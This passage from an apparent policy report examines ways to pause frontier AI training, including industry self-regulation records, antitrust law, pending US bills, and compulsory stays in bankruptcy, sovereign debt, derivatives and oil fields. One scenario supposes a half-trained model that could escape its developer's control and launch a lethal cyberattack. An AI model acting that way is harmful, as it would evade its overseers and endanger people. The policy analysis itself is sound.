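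King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Comparing the totals directly would have been misleading, because the plants differed in size and products and some chemicals are much more poisonous than others. Their method had four steps:

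1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.
2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant of a given size. A plant's score was E − E*, its actual emissions minus the expected ones, on a standardised scale.
3. They averaged the plants' scores to give each company a score, counting larger plants more heavily.
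4. They measured how much the score fell over the next year, and compared members with non-members after allowing for size, public visibility, how dirty the company already was and what it made.

The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where companies' scores typically varied by about 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the code had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

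The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In a separate comparison with the years before the code, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also have made careless companies look careful.

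The method has limits. Members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and the main comparisons of members with non-members explain less than 7 per cent of the variation in improvement. But later work supports the finding on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants up to 2001, adjusted for the kind of company that joins, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent.

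The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. One possible reason that the results for accidents and emissions differed is that an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while ordinary emissions seldom do. King and Lenox had pointed out that the companies aimed to protect their reputation and cared about pollution only as far as it affected that.

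The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have made shirking harder. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents either. Certifiers can tell a company it is falling short, but they cannot fine it or close the plant.

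### Why nuclear operators policed each other

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its inspectors, who include experienced staff from other operators, visit every plant and judge how well it is run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the operators' commitment to their recognition that the actions of any one of them affect all the rest. A second accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also makes all operators contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed its owner's insurance.

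Joseph Rees made the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other*. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them, so an operator that cut corners could not take many customers from a careful one. The NRC could also step in, as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its private findings on a plant. Both times the commission did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

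Not everyone credits INPO's success to the threat of federal intervention. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes it instead to harsh private reviews and the involvement of chief executives. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, quotes an official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the NRC was that weak, either peer pressure mattered more or INPO achieved less than its admirers believe. However, the shutdown order shows that the threat of federal intervention was at least sometimes real.

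The evidence for INPO's success is also less rigorous than the research on Responsible Care, because every US operator belongs, leaving no non-members for comparison. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. This measures reliability, which is related to safety but distinct from it, and better fuel and maintenance could also have raised it. Because a reactor that runs more often earns its owner more money, INPO's members could profit by following its advice, whereas a developer that pauses training gives up the chance of a better model.

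### What the successes shared

The two laboratory halts, INPO and the long halt in nuclear testing after 1996 have the best claims to success. In each, the main participants had fairly little to gain by not complying. In the laboratory halts and at INPO, a funder or regulator also had power over the participants. The nuclear powers of 1958 had a great deal to gain by testing, and no authority above them. The chemical companies could save money by quietly not complying, and their association would not punish them.

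Andrew King's research on industry codes led him to a similar view. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks. Effective programmes also give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care has had outside checks since 2005, but they have not brought the intended improvement.

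Having few participants helps a moratorium, but the 1958 pause in nuclear testing had only three and still collapsed. Frontier AI also has few leading actors with much to gain, but training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests because they produce no flash or fallout. Frontier AI companies most resemble the nuclear plant operators that formed INPO in that an accident at one could bring regulation or public anger on all of them.

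Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Even five yes-or-no features give 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The successes also tend to combine a small temptation with a powerful outsider, so they give little indication of whether either would be enough alone. The sample is also skewed, because all five cases are famous, four are mainly American, and moratoria that were proposed but never joined rarely have histories written about them. The success rate among these cases would therefore exaggerate how often voluntary restraint works.

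Past moratoria are mainly useful for disproving sweeping claims. Biologists voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, which refutes the claim that competitors never stop without a law. The Soviet Union's nuclear tests in 1961 show that a rival may break a moratorium openly.

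## How national law could bind every developer in a country

Antitrust law helped keep the chemical industry's code weak, and it would be a bigger obstacle for AI developers. If they signed a contract to pause together, a US court might rule it illegal. Congress could permit such contracts or order every developer to stop, but only an order would bind a developer that doesn't want to pause.

### A safety agreement that looks like a cartel

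Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so a court won't consider any justification for them. For example, if three steelmakers agree to shut one furnace each, they can't defend the agreement by showing that it reduced air pollution.

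Felstead, whose research covers antitrust and AI safety, points out that a joint pause would limit output, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. He cites NCAA v. Board of Regents, a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football games. The Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn output limits per se. It applied the more lenient rule of reason only because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, and the NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it hard to claim that exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

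If a court did apply the rule of reason, the developers would argue that the pause made the public safer. The precedent against them is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

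The legal risk depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's designs for a pause the developers use. Felstead has little concern about voluntary pausing, because section 1 applies only to agreements and a company that stops by itself has not made one. A pausing agreement carries much more risk. Contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still halt another's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single restraint.

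Conditional promises are harder to classify as a company's own decision or an agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI and start assisting it. Stopping could count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting presumably needs the other company's consent, which might turn the promise into an agreement. Similarly, if Anthropic publicly offered to stop if others did, and Google then stopped, a plaintiff could argue that Google had accepted the offer.

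Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought or sold anything, so customers can't prevent it by choosing a more careful supplier. A court might therefore look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test. But the people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire its engineer either, so the main difference from the engineers' case is scale. The Court also said in 1978 that an industry with special reasons to avoid competition should take them to Congress.

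A developer that expected to win an antitrust lawsuit might still want to avoid one. Successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes the effect on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones. Companies may use antitrust as an excuse not to cooperate, and the article is by people who advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law. But the Forum's members have little reason to invent an obstacle to fighting distillation, because it helps their competitors.

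### Permission to pause

Existing antitrust protections are poorly suited to a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from being treated as automatically illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A company can ask the department to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security.

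Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the federal government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress designed the Act mainly to secure supplies, so using it to hold back a product would go beyond its main purpose. A pause under section 708 would also need the president's support, and no company would have to join.

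The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would give permission more directly. It would exempt agreements to delay training, development or release if their purpose is to reduce one of several listed risks. These include help with biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, and dangerous self-improvement. The exemption has three conditions:

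1. Before the pause starts, the developers notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and of what they will delay.
2. If someone sues, the developers must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce that risk. Any other purpose must be insubstantial.
3. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop the pause by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall.

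The second condition is hard to meet because a pause can also serve a company's commercial interests. The market leader keeps its lead and saves the cost of a training run, and a start-up that sued could cite both as motives. The third condition would help an administration that opposed pausing. One of the listed risks is China developing AI in a way that threatens national security, so the attorney general could argue that an American pause makes this more likely.

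In September 2026, senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption would remove one obstacle for developers willing to pause, but an unwilling developer could keep training.

### What regulators can already do

No law in the European Union or the United States gives a regulator a clear power to halt a training run for safety reasons. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Since August 2026, the Commission can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

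These powers apply to models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market, so the Commission could keep a new model out of Europe but would struggle to stop the training run that produces it. A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes a little further, because developers that signed its safety chapter promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As with the Seoul commitments, each developer decides what is acceptable.

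California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework included a promise to pause at a certain level of danger, training past that level would break the law. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could remove a promise to pause before it had to pause, much as Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

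New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are similar to California's SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups the three as closely related laws in a passage about transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Such rules can expose a dangerous training run, but they don't let a state official stop it.

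The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, including broken public promises. It has often used this power in privacy cases, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order about its promises to users. If a developer advertised that it had paused and then trained in secret, the commission could call the claim deceptive, provided it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It might be hard to show that the pause mattered to them, because a bank that rents a chatbot may not care whether the developer is training the next one. If the developer openly withdrew its promise before resuming, there might be no deception.

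The usual remedy is an order to stop misleading people, which a developer could obey by announcing that it was training again. The commission has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos because the company had misled those users. That settlement depended on how Everalbum got its data. If a developer had only broken a promise to pause, it would not have got its data by misleading anyone, so the commission would have a weaker case for making it delete the model.

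According to Just Security, the US government also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because it was worried about what they could do. Export controls limit who may receive a technology across a border, and a company can usually comply while continuing to train models at home.

### A law that stops the run

A statutory pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, Felstead writes, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress would have to decide which training runs the statute covers, what triggers the halt, who makes that decision, how breaches are punished and when the halt ends. Two bills from 2026 differ greatly on these points. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte with Trahan, a Democrat, would let the government halt one developer's dangerous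 model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt the most advanced development nationwide. The details below come from the FRONTIER Act's July text, which Trahan has since revised.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered work** | Named models from one developer, above 10²⁶ operations | The most advanced AI systems of all developers |
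| **Trigger** | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The law taking effect |
| **Regulator** | The Secretary of Commerce | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| **Penalty** | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases; loss of a company's federal charter |
| **End** | After 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, unless renewed | When the department has staff and safety rules |

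Suppose an outside auditor finds that one of the largest developers, company A, has a half-trained model that could soon escape the company's control and launch a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Under the July text, the auditor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. If the danger leaves no time for a warning, the Secretary can halt development immediately with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Company A can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A final order lasts another 90 days, so the longest halt without a renewal is 135 days. The order would also cover A's affiliates, modified versions of the model, and new models trained largely on its outputs.

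Even if Company B's model had the same dangerous capability, B could keep training until the Secretary made a separate finding about B. The FRONTIER Act could pause the whole industry only through a set of orders, each with its own evidence and open to challenge. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would stop both companies at once.

The July text is also unclear about when it begins to cover a new training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a run is not covered until it passes that figure. A run planned at 10²⁷ operations would reach it a tenth of the way through. The Secretary's power over "development" suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished models, but a clearer definition would include any run that the developer expects to exceed the threshold. Under the July text, the regulator could raise the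 compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could tighten the limit as training becomes more efficient.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would not depend on a finding about any particular model. It would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A president could therefore shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that current models already meet that description, and the definition, like the limit in the 2023 letter, is hard to apply before training.

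In March, Sanders had proposed a less direct measure with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause keeping the moratorium in force until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends it. Developers could keep training in their existing data centres, so the bill would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any training run. If Congress were deadlocked, the moratorium would continue indefinitely, whereas a FRONTIER order expires unless the Secretary acts again.

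Other bills focus on finished or running systems. S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they had complied with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

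None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote in favour. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. President Trump prefers the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a reason to pass lighter rules.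 According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the Senate's 60-vote rule favours bipartisan bills, such as the FRONTIER Act. On that view, a power to halt one model would be more likely to pass than a general pause.

### Authority, and its abuse

A president might try to impose a pause without a new statute by stretching defence or emergency powers, but courts would probably be sceptical. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a pause on frontier AI training would surely be one. A statute that expressly covered training would meet this objection.

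Developers could still argue that a pause is unconstitutional, and might claim that training a model is a form of speech or that a pause takes their property without compensation. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of the property argument in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), holding that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The case concerned land, and because the moratorium was temporary, the ruling supports a pause with an end date better than one that could last for decades.

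An official who can halt a company's most valuable project can also use that power to punish a critic or help a friend. To limit such abuse, the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give reasons for each order and notify Congress within three days, and it lets the developer challenge the order in court. The July text would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent improvised restrictions, but it might also leave the government without a useful alternative if the Secretary refused to act.

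### Whether a pause protects the leaders

Aidan Gomez has complained about a few powerful companies writing everyone's rules. His complaint applies most strongly to a private agreement, whose terms the companies choose. But a statutory pause could also protect these companies, because they would already have good models to sell while the law kept newcomers from training better ones.

How much a legal limit on training compute protects the leading developers depends on where Congress sets it. Suppose the leader's best model took 10²⁷ operations to train and a newcomer's took 10²⁵. If the law forbids runs above 10²⁶, the newcomer can use ten times as much compute as before, but still only a tenth of what the leader used. The leader then sells a model that competitors may not match by using the same amount of compute. If the limit is 10²⁷, the newcomer can catch up while the leader waits. A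 limit therefore strengthens the leaders' position if it is below the largest completed run, and otherwise weakens it. The higher limit is less safe, however, because it lets more companies build models as powerful as the most dangerous existing ones.

Compliance costs can also favour large companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An emergency order could apply to a developer of any size that had trained a frontier model. That seems right, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. During a statutory pause, antitrust law would still forbid developers to agree on prices or divide up customers.

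### Moving the run abroad

A developer under a national pause could rent a data centre in another country and train there. Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad, but courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, which would make it harder to hand the work to a foreign subsidiary. Courts would be more likely to apply the Act abroad if it expressly covered training outside the United States.

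A company could try to avoid a national pause by moving its headquarters abroad. Building data centres there would take far longer than changing its legal address, and the company would still need chips, electricity and engineers. The US government could refuse to license exports of advanced chips to it and ban American sales of any model trained in breach of the pause. Losing American customers would severely hurt a company that needs their revenue to pay for computing. A US state has less control, because a developer can move a training run from California to Texas without crossing a customs border or needing an export licence.

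These measures work only on companies that depend on the country for equipment, staff or sales, so a foreign developer that needs none of these could ignore the pause.

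## Stays on creditors and oil producers who had not agreed

When a company can't pay its debts, each lender gains by seizing its property before the others do. Companies drilling into the same oil field likewise gain by pumping faster than their neighbours. Both races destroy value, and some participants in each refuse to slow down. Legislators and courts have sometimes forced them to. Voluntary restraints also exist, so we can compare how many took part in the binding and voluntary versions.

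### Every creditor stops at once

Suppose a company owes ten creditors 10 each. It is worth 80 if it keeps operating, but only 50 if the creditors carry off its machines and stock. If they all wait and share the business, each gets 8. A creditor that grabs assets while the others wait gets its full 10. If they all grab, the fastest five get 10 each and the other five get nothing. Each creditor does better by grabbing, whatever the others do, but when they all grab, they get 30 less in total than if they had all waited.

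US bankruptcy law stops all ten creditors at the same moment. When the company files for bankruptcy, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code imposes an automatic stay, "applicable to all entities", on lawsuits, seizures and most other attempts to collect earlier debts. The stay takes effect without the creditors' consent or a judge's order. It applies even to creditors who haven't heard of the filing, according to *The Effect of the Bankruptcy Automatic Stay on State Court Litigation*. Anything they do in violation of the stay is void, and those who knowingly violate it risk contempt of court and damages. Friedland writes in *An Overview of the Automatic Stay* that the stay replaces a "race to the courthouse" and protects creditors from one another as well as the debtor from creditors.

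A creditor that tows the company's truck during the stay has to return it, so the creditor gains nothing by acting first. A training run that broke a pause would be harder to undo. A court could order the developer to delete the model, but the engineers would remember what they had learned, and copies might survive.

A creditor can ask the court to lift the stay, which then lapses after 30 days unless the court extends it after a hearing where the debtor has to prove most of its case. Without these limits, a hopeless company could spend its creditors' money trying to survive. If the company reorganises, its creditors vote on a plan in classes. A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors voting, holding at least two-thirds of the value, are in favour. The plan then binds those who voted against it, but they must receive at least as much as they would if the company closed and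 sold everything, which is 5 in the example.

Outside bankruptcy, the ten creditors would need a private agreement, known as a workout, which binds only those who sign. If nine sign and the tenth insists on full payment, the tenth gets 10 and the others share the remaining 70, or about 7.8 each. They still do better than in a breakup, but each would rather have been the tenth. If six hold out, the four who signed get 5 each, no more than the average in a breakup. Creditors therefore tend to sign only if nearly everyone else does, and a single refusal can defeat the deal. Workouts are harder still for US corporate bonds, because the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 generally prevents a majority of bondholders from voting away an objector's right to payment.

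### A debt suspension that one private lender joined

Countries can't file for bankruptcy, so no court can stop all their creditors from collecting. In April 2020, the G20 group of large economies agreed to suspend debt payments the poorest countries owed to governments, and asked private lenders to do the same voluntarily. The World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022) reports that 48 of 73 eligible countries took part and that governments suspended an estimated $12.9 billion of payments by the end of 2021, but that only one private creditor joined.

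The G20 asked lenders to let borrowers pay later, on terms meant to leave the value of the debt unchanged. But private lenders did better by continuing to collect than by waiting, because the payments that governments suspended left borrowers with more cash to pay everyone else. *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021), by the debt relief campaign group Debt Justice, calculated that 46 countries had only 23 per cent of their external payments suspended between May 2020 and June 2021. Private creditors collected $14.9 billion from those countries, more than any other group of lenders.

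Chinese creditors held 30 per cent of the claims on the 46 countries but provided 63 per cent of the relief, according to SAIS-CARI (2023), a research centre on China and Africa. It found that Chinese banks later became more resistant because they had the impression that other lenders were free riding. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, adds that some state lenders reclassified their loans as private to escape the rules for governments. They had a reason to do so because relief was voluntary for private lenders.

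Only one private lender took part, but that overstates how often lenders refused, because the G20 wanted them to join only when a borrower asked. Of the first 43 countries in the scheme, only three had approached their private creditors, GlobalCapital reported. Many governments feared that asking would make it harder to borrow later. Lenders also did little to encourage requests. Their trade body, the Institute of International Finance, insisted that participation be voluntary and said each creditor would have to decide for itself whether the terms preserved the value of its loan, according to VoxEU.

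Collective action clauses are a binding alternative. A government includes such a clause in a bond at issue, allowing a large majority of holders, often 75 per cent by value, to change the payment terms for all of them. Argentina has restructured its debt both with and without these clauses. When it defaulted in 2001, its main New York bonds had none, and holders of about 76 per cent of the debt accepted its 2005 offer. A second offer in 2010 raised the total above 90 per cent. Some of the remaining holders sued, and in 2014 US court orders stopped Argentina from paying even the bondholders who had accepted. In 2016, Argentina paid the main holdouts billions of dollars.

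In August 2020, a few months after the G20 launched its suspension, Argentina restructured another $65 billion of bonds. This time holders of about 93.5 per cent agreed, and collective action clauses raised the share restructured to 99 per cent. The clauses probably also persuaded more holders to agree, since a holder gains little by refusing if the majority can bind it anyway. Some of the improvement, however, came from Argentina offering better terms than in 2005. It had also already missed a payment, so its creditors had more reason to settle than lenders to a country that was still paying.

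Someone who buys a bond with a collective action clause has agreed to the voting rule, though not to its result. Greece went further in 2012 by adding such clauses to existing bonds by law. Holders of about 86 per cent of the bonds under Greek law accepted its offer, and the new clauses bound the rest. Parliament could not change the bonds issued under foreign law, mostly English law. Investors with about €6 billion of those bonds refused the offer, and Greece went on paying them in full.

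### Reaching investors through their banks

Congress largely exempted derivatives from the automatic stay. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. If one side goes bankrupt, the other can usually end the contract at once and sell the collateral. Lehman Brothers' trading partners did this in large numbers when the investment bank failed in September 2008. The Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) calls these terminations a key driver of the instability that followed. Such terminations can force a failing bank to sell assets cheaply, which lowers the value of similar assets at healthy banks.

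In 2010, Congress created a procedure for the failure of a major financial company. It includes a stay that stops trading partners from ending derivatives contracts because of the failure, generally until 5 p.m. on the next business day, while a federal agency tries to move the contracts to a solvent company. If the agency succeeds, the stay becomes permanent. But banks trade derivatives across borders, and a foreign court might not respect an American stay.

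Regulators asked the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the market's trade body, for a contractual solution. In November 2014, it opened a protocol whose signatories agree to respect each other's national stays. Eighteen major banks signed at the launch. They had already promised their regulators that they would join, according to Mayer Brown's *The ISDA Resolution Stay Protocol* (2014), so their decision was not entirely voluntary. The law firm counted more than 100 signatories on the first day. Many were presumably affiliates of the 18, since another ISDA document mentions only "several additional institutions" besides the big banks.

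Pension funds and asset managers did not sign. ISDA's *Resolution Stay Protocol*, a background note, explains that they have a legal duty to their clients, who could sue them for voluntarily giving up a valuable right. A fund that signed would have been stuck with a failing bank while other funds left. The stay would have made the market safer, but the fund's clients would have received only a small part of the benefit.

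Under ISDA's *Resolution Protocol*, the 18 banks could withdraw from the part covering a country's stay if regulators did not bring the rest of the market under that stay within a set time. Anthropic's promise to slow down if every rival did was also conditional, but the banks restrained themselves first and gave regulators time to bind the others. ISDA (2018) reports that 21 large banks joined the revised 2015 protocol, which was still a small part of the market by number.

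The Federal Reserve had no general power to tell investors such as foreign pension funds what to sign, but it regulated the largest US banks and the US operations of the largest foreign ones. In 2017, it required those banks to put the stays into their derivatives and similar contracts, and other US bank regulators adopted matching rules. The new terms also stop customers of a healthy subsidiary from ending their contracts because its parent has failed. According to Sidley (2018), from January 2019 a covered bank could not make a new trade of this kind with a customer unless the customer's existing contracts with it also changed.

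Paul, Weiss (2018), another law firm, told investors that no rule required them to join the protocol. In practice, as JD Supra put it, they could accept the new terms or stop trading with the biggest banks. That choice also made it easier for a fund to sign and still satisfy its duty to clients, because signing now kept its access to the largest dealers. Before the rule, a fund that signed gave up a right and got nothing in return.

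The 2015 protocol had 400 parties by November 2024, according to ISDA. That count is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because investors could instead join a separate US protocol written in 2018 or amend their contracts one at a time. Coverage is a better comparison. The 2014 protocol changed only contracts between two signatories. By January 2020, the US rule applied to the banks' contracts with customers of every kind, with a few exceptions, such as contracts with no relevant right to leave.

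Some customers complained that the rule moved the cost of a bank's failure onto people who had done nothing wrong. Others told the Federal Reserve that only Congress should take away contractual rights. The same objections would apply if a government imposed an AI pause by forbidding the cloud companies it regulates to rent computing power to any developer that refused to pause. This method would be strong only while developers had few other sources of computing power, just as the bank rule depended on investors needing the largest dealers.

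### Three rules for sharing an oil field

Oil moves underground, and under the American "rule of capture" it belongs to whoever pumps it out. When several companies lease parts of one field, each has reason to drill before its neighbours drain the oil beneath it. Fast pumping lowers the pressure that pushes oil to the surface and can permanently trap much of the oil. Unitisation remedies this by having one company run the whole field while all the leaseholders share the proceeds.

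Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite a trade journal's estimate from the 1940s that early unitisation could raise recovery from some fields to two to five times the level under unrestrained production. They compared three states with different rules for leaseholders who refuse to join a unit. The figures below give the percentage of each state's oil that came from units covering a whole field.

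| State | Who could bind the rest | 1948 | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Nobody; every leaseholder had to agree | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Oklahoma | 85% of leaseholders from 1945; 63%, weighted by acreage, from 1951 | 9 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| Wyoming, mainly federal land | A majority, usually before drilling | 58 | 55 | 70 | 82 |

Texas antitrust laws effectively banned unitisation until 1949, when the state allowed companies to form units but did not require them to. Over the next 26 years, the share of oil from complete units rose from zero to a fifth. Companies cooperated slowly, and often only once a field was running down. If Congress gave AI developers only an antitrust exemption, it could expect similarly limited cooperation.

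In Oklahoma, the share rose from 11 per cent in 1951, when the state lowered its threshold, to 25 per cent four years later. The data begin after the first compulsory law of 1945, so they include no figure from before compulsion. Better evidence that compulsion mattered comes from 261 Oklahoma fields with records of how many leaseholders agreed. In 134 of them (51 per cent), at least one leaseholder had not agreed. Under the Texas rule, each of those units would have had to wait, win over the objectors or go ahead without them.

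After also adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that by 1975 federal policy had raised Wyoming's share 59 percentage points above what Texas rules would have produced, and that Oklahoma's law had added 14. Their estimate for Oklahoma over the whole period is 37 points. The actual gap between Oklahoma and Texas never exceeded 24 points, so this estimate looks high and depends heavily on the adjustments. The states may also have chosen different laws because they had different fields and landowners. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that landownership patterns partly explain why the Texas and Oklahoma statutes differ.

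The Texas figures leave out a lot of cooperation. Companies formed partial units without those who refused, and in 1971 the 15 largest partial units produced 26 per cent of the state's oil, compared with 14 per cent from complete units. Weaver (1986) found that Texas had achieved substantial unitisation without the compulsory statute that every other oil and gas state had passed by 1985. But partial units are wasteful. In the Slaughter field in west Texas, companies formed 28 separate units and drilled 427 extra wells along the boundaries, at about $360,000 each, to stop oil moving between units.

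A partial unit recovers most of the oil that a complete one would. In 1957, one trade journal estimated that a partial unit would recover 39 per cent of the oil in the ground and a complete unit 44 per cent. A partial AI pause may achieve much less of what a complete pause would, because a single developer outside it can keep advancing the frontier.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead

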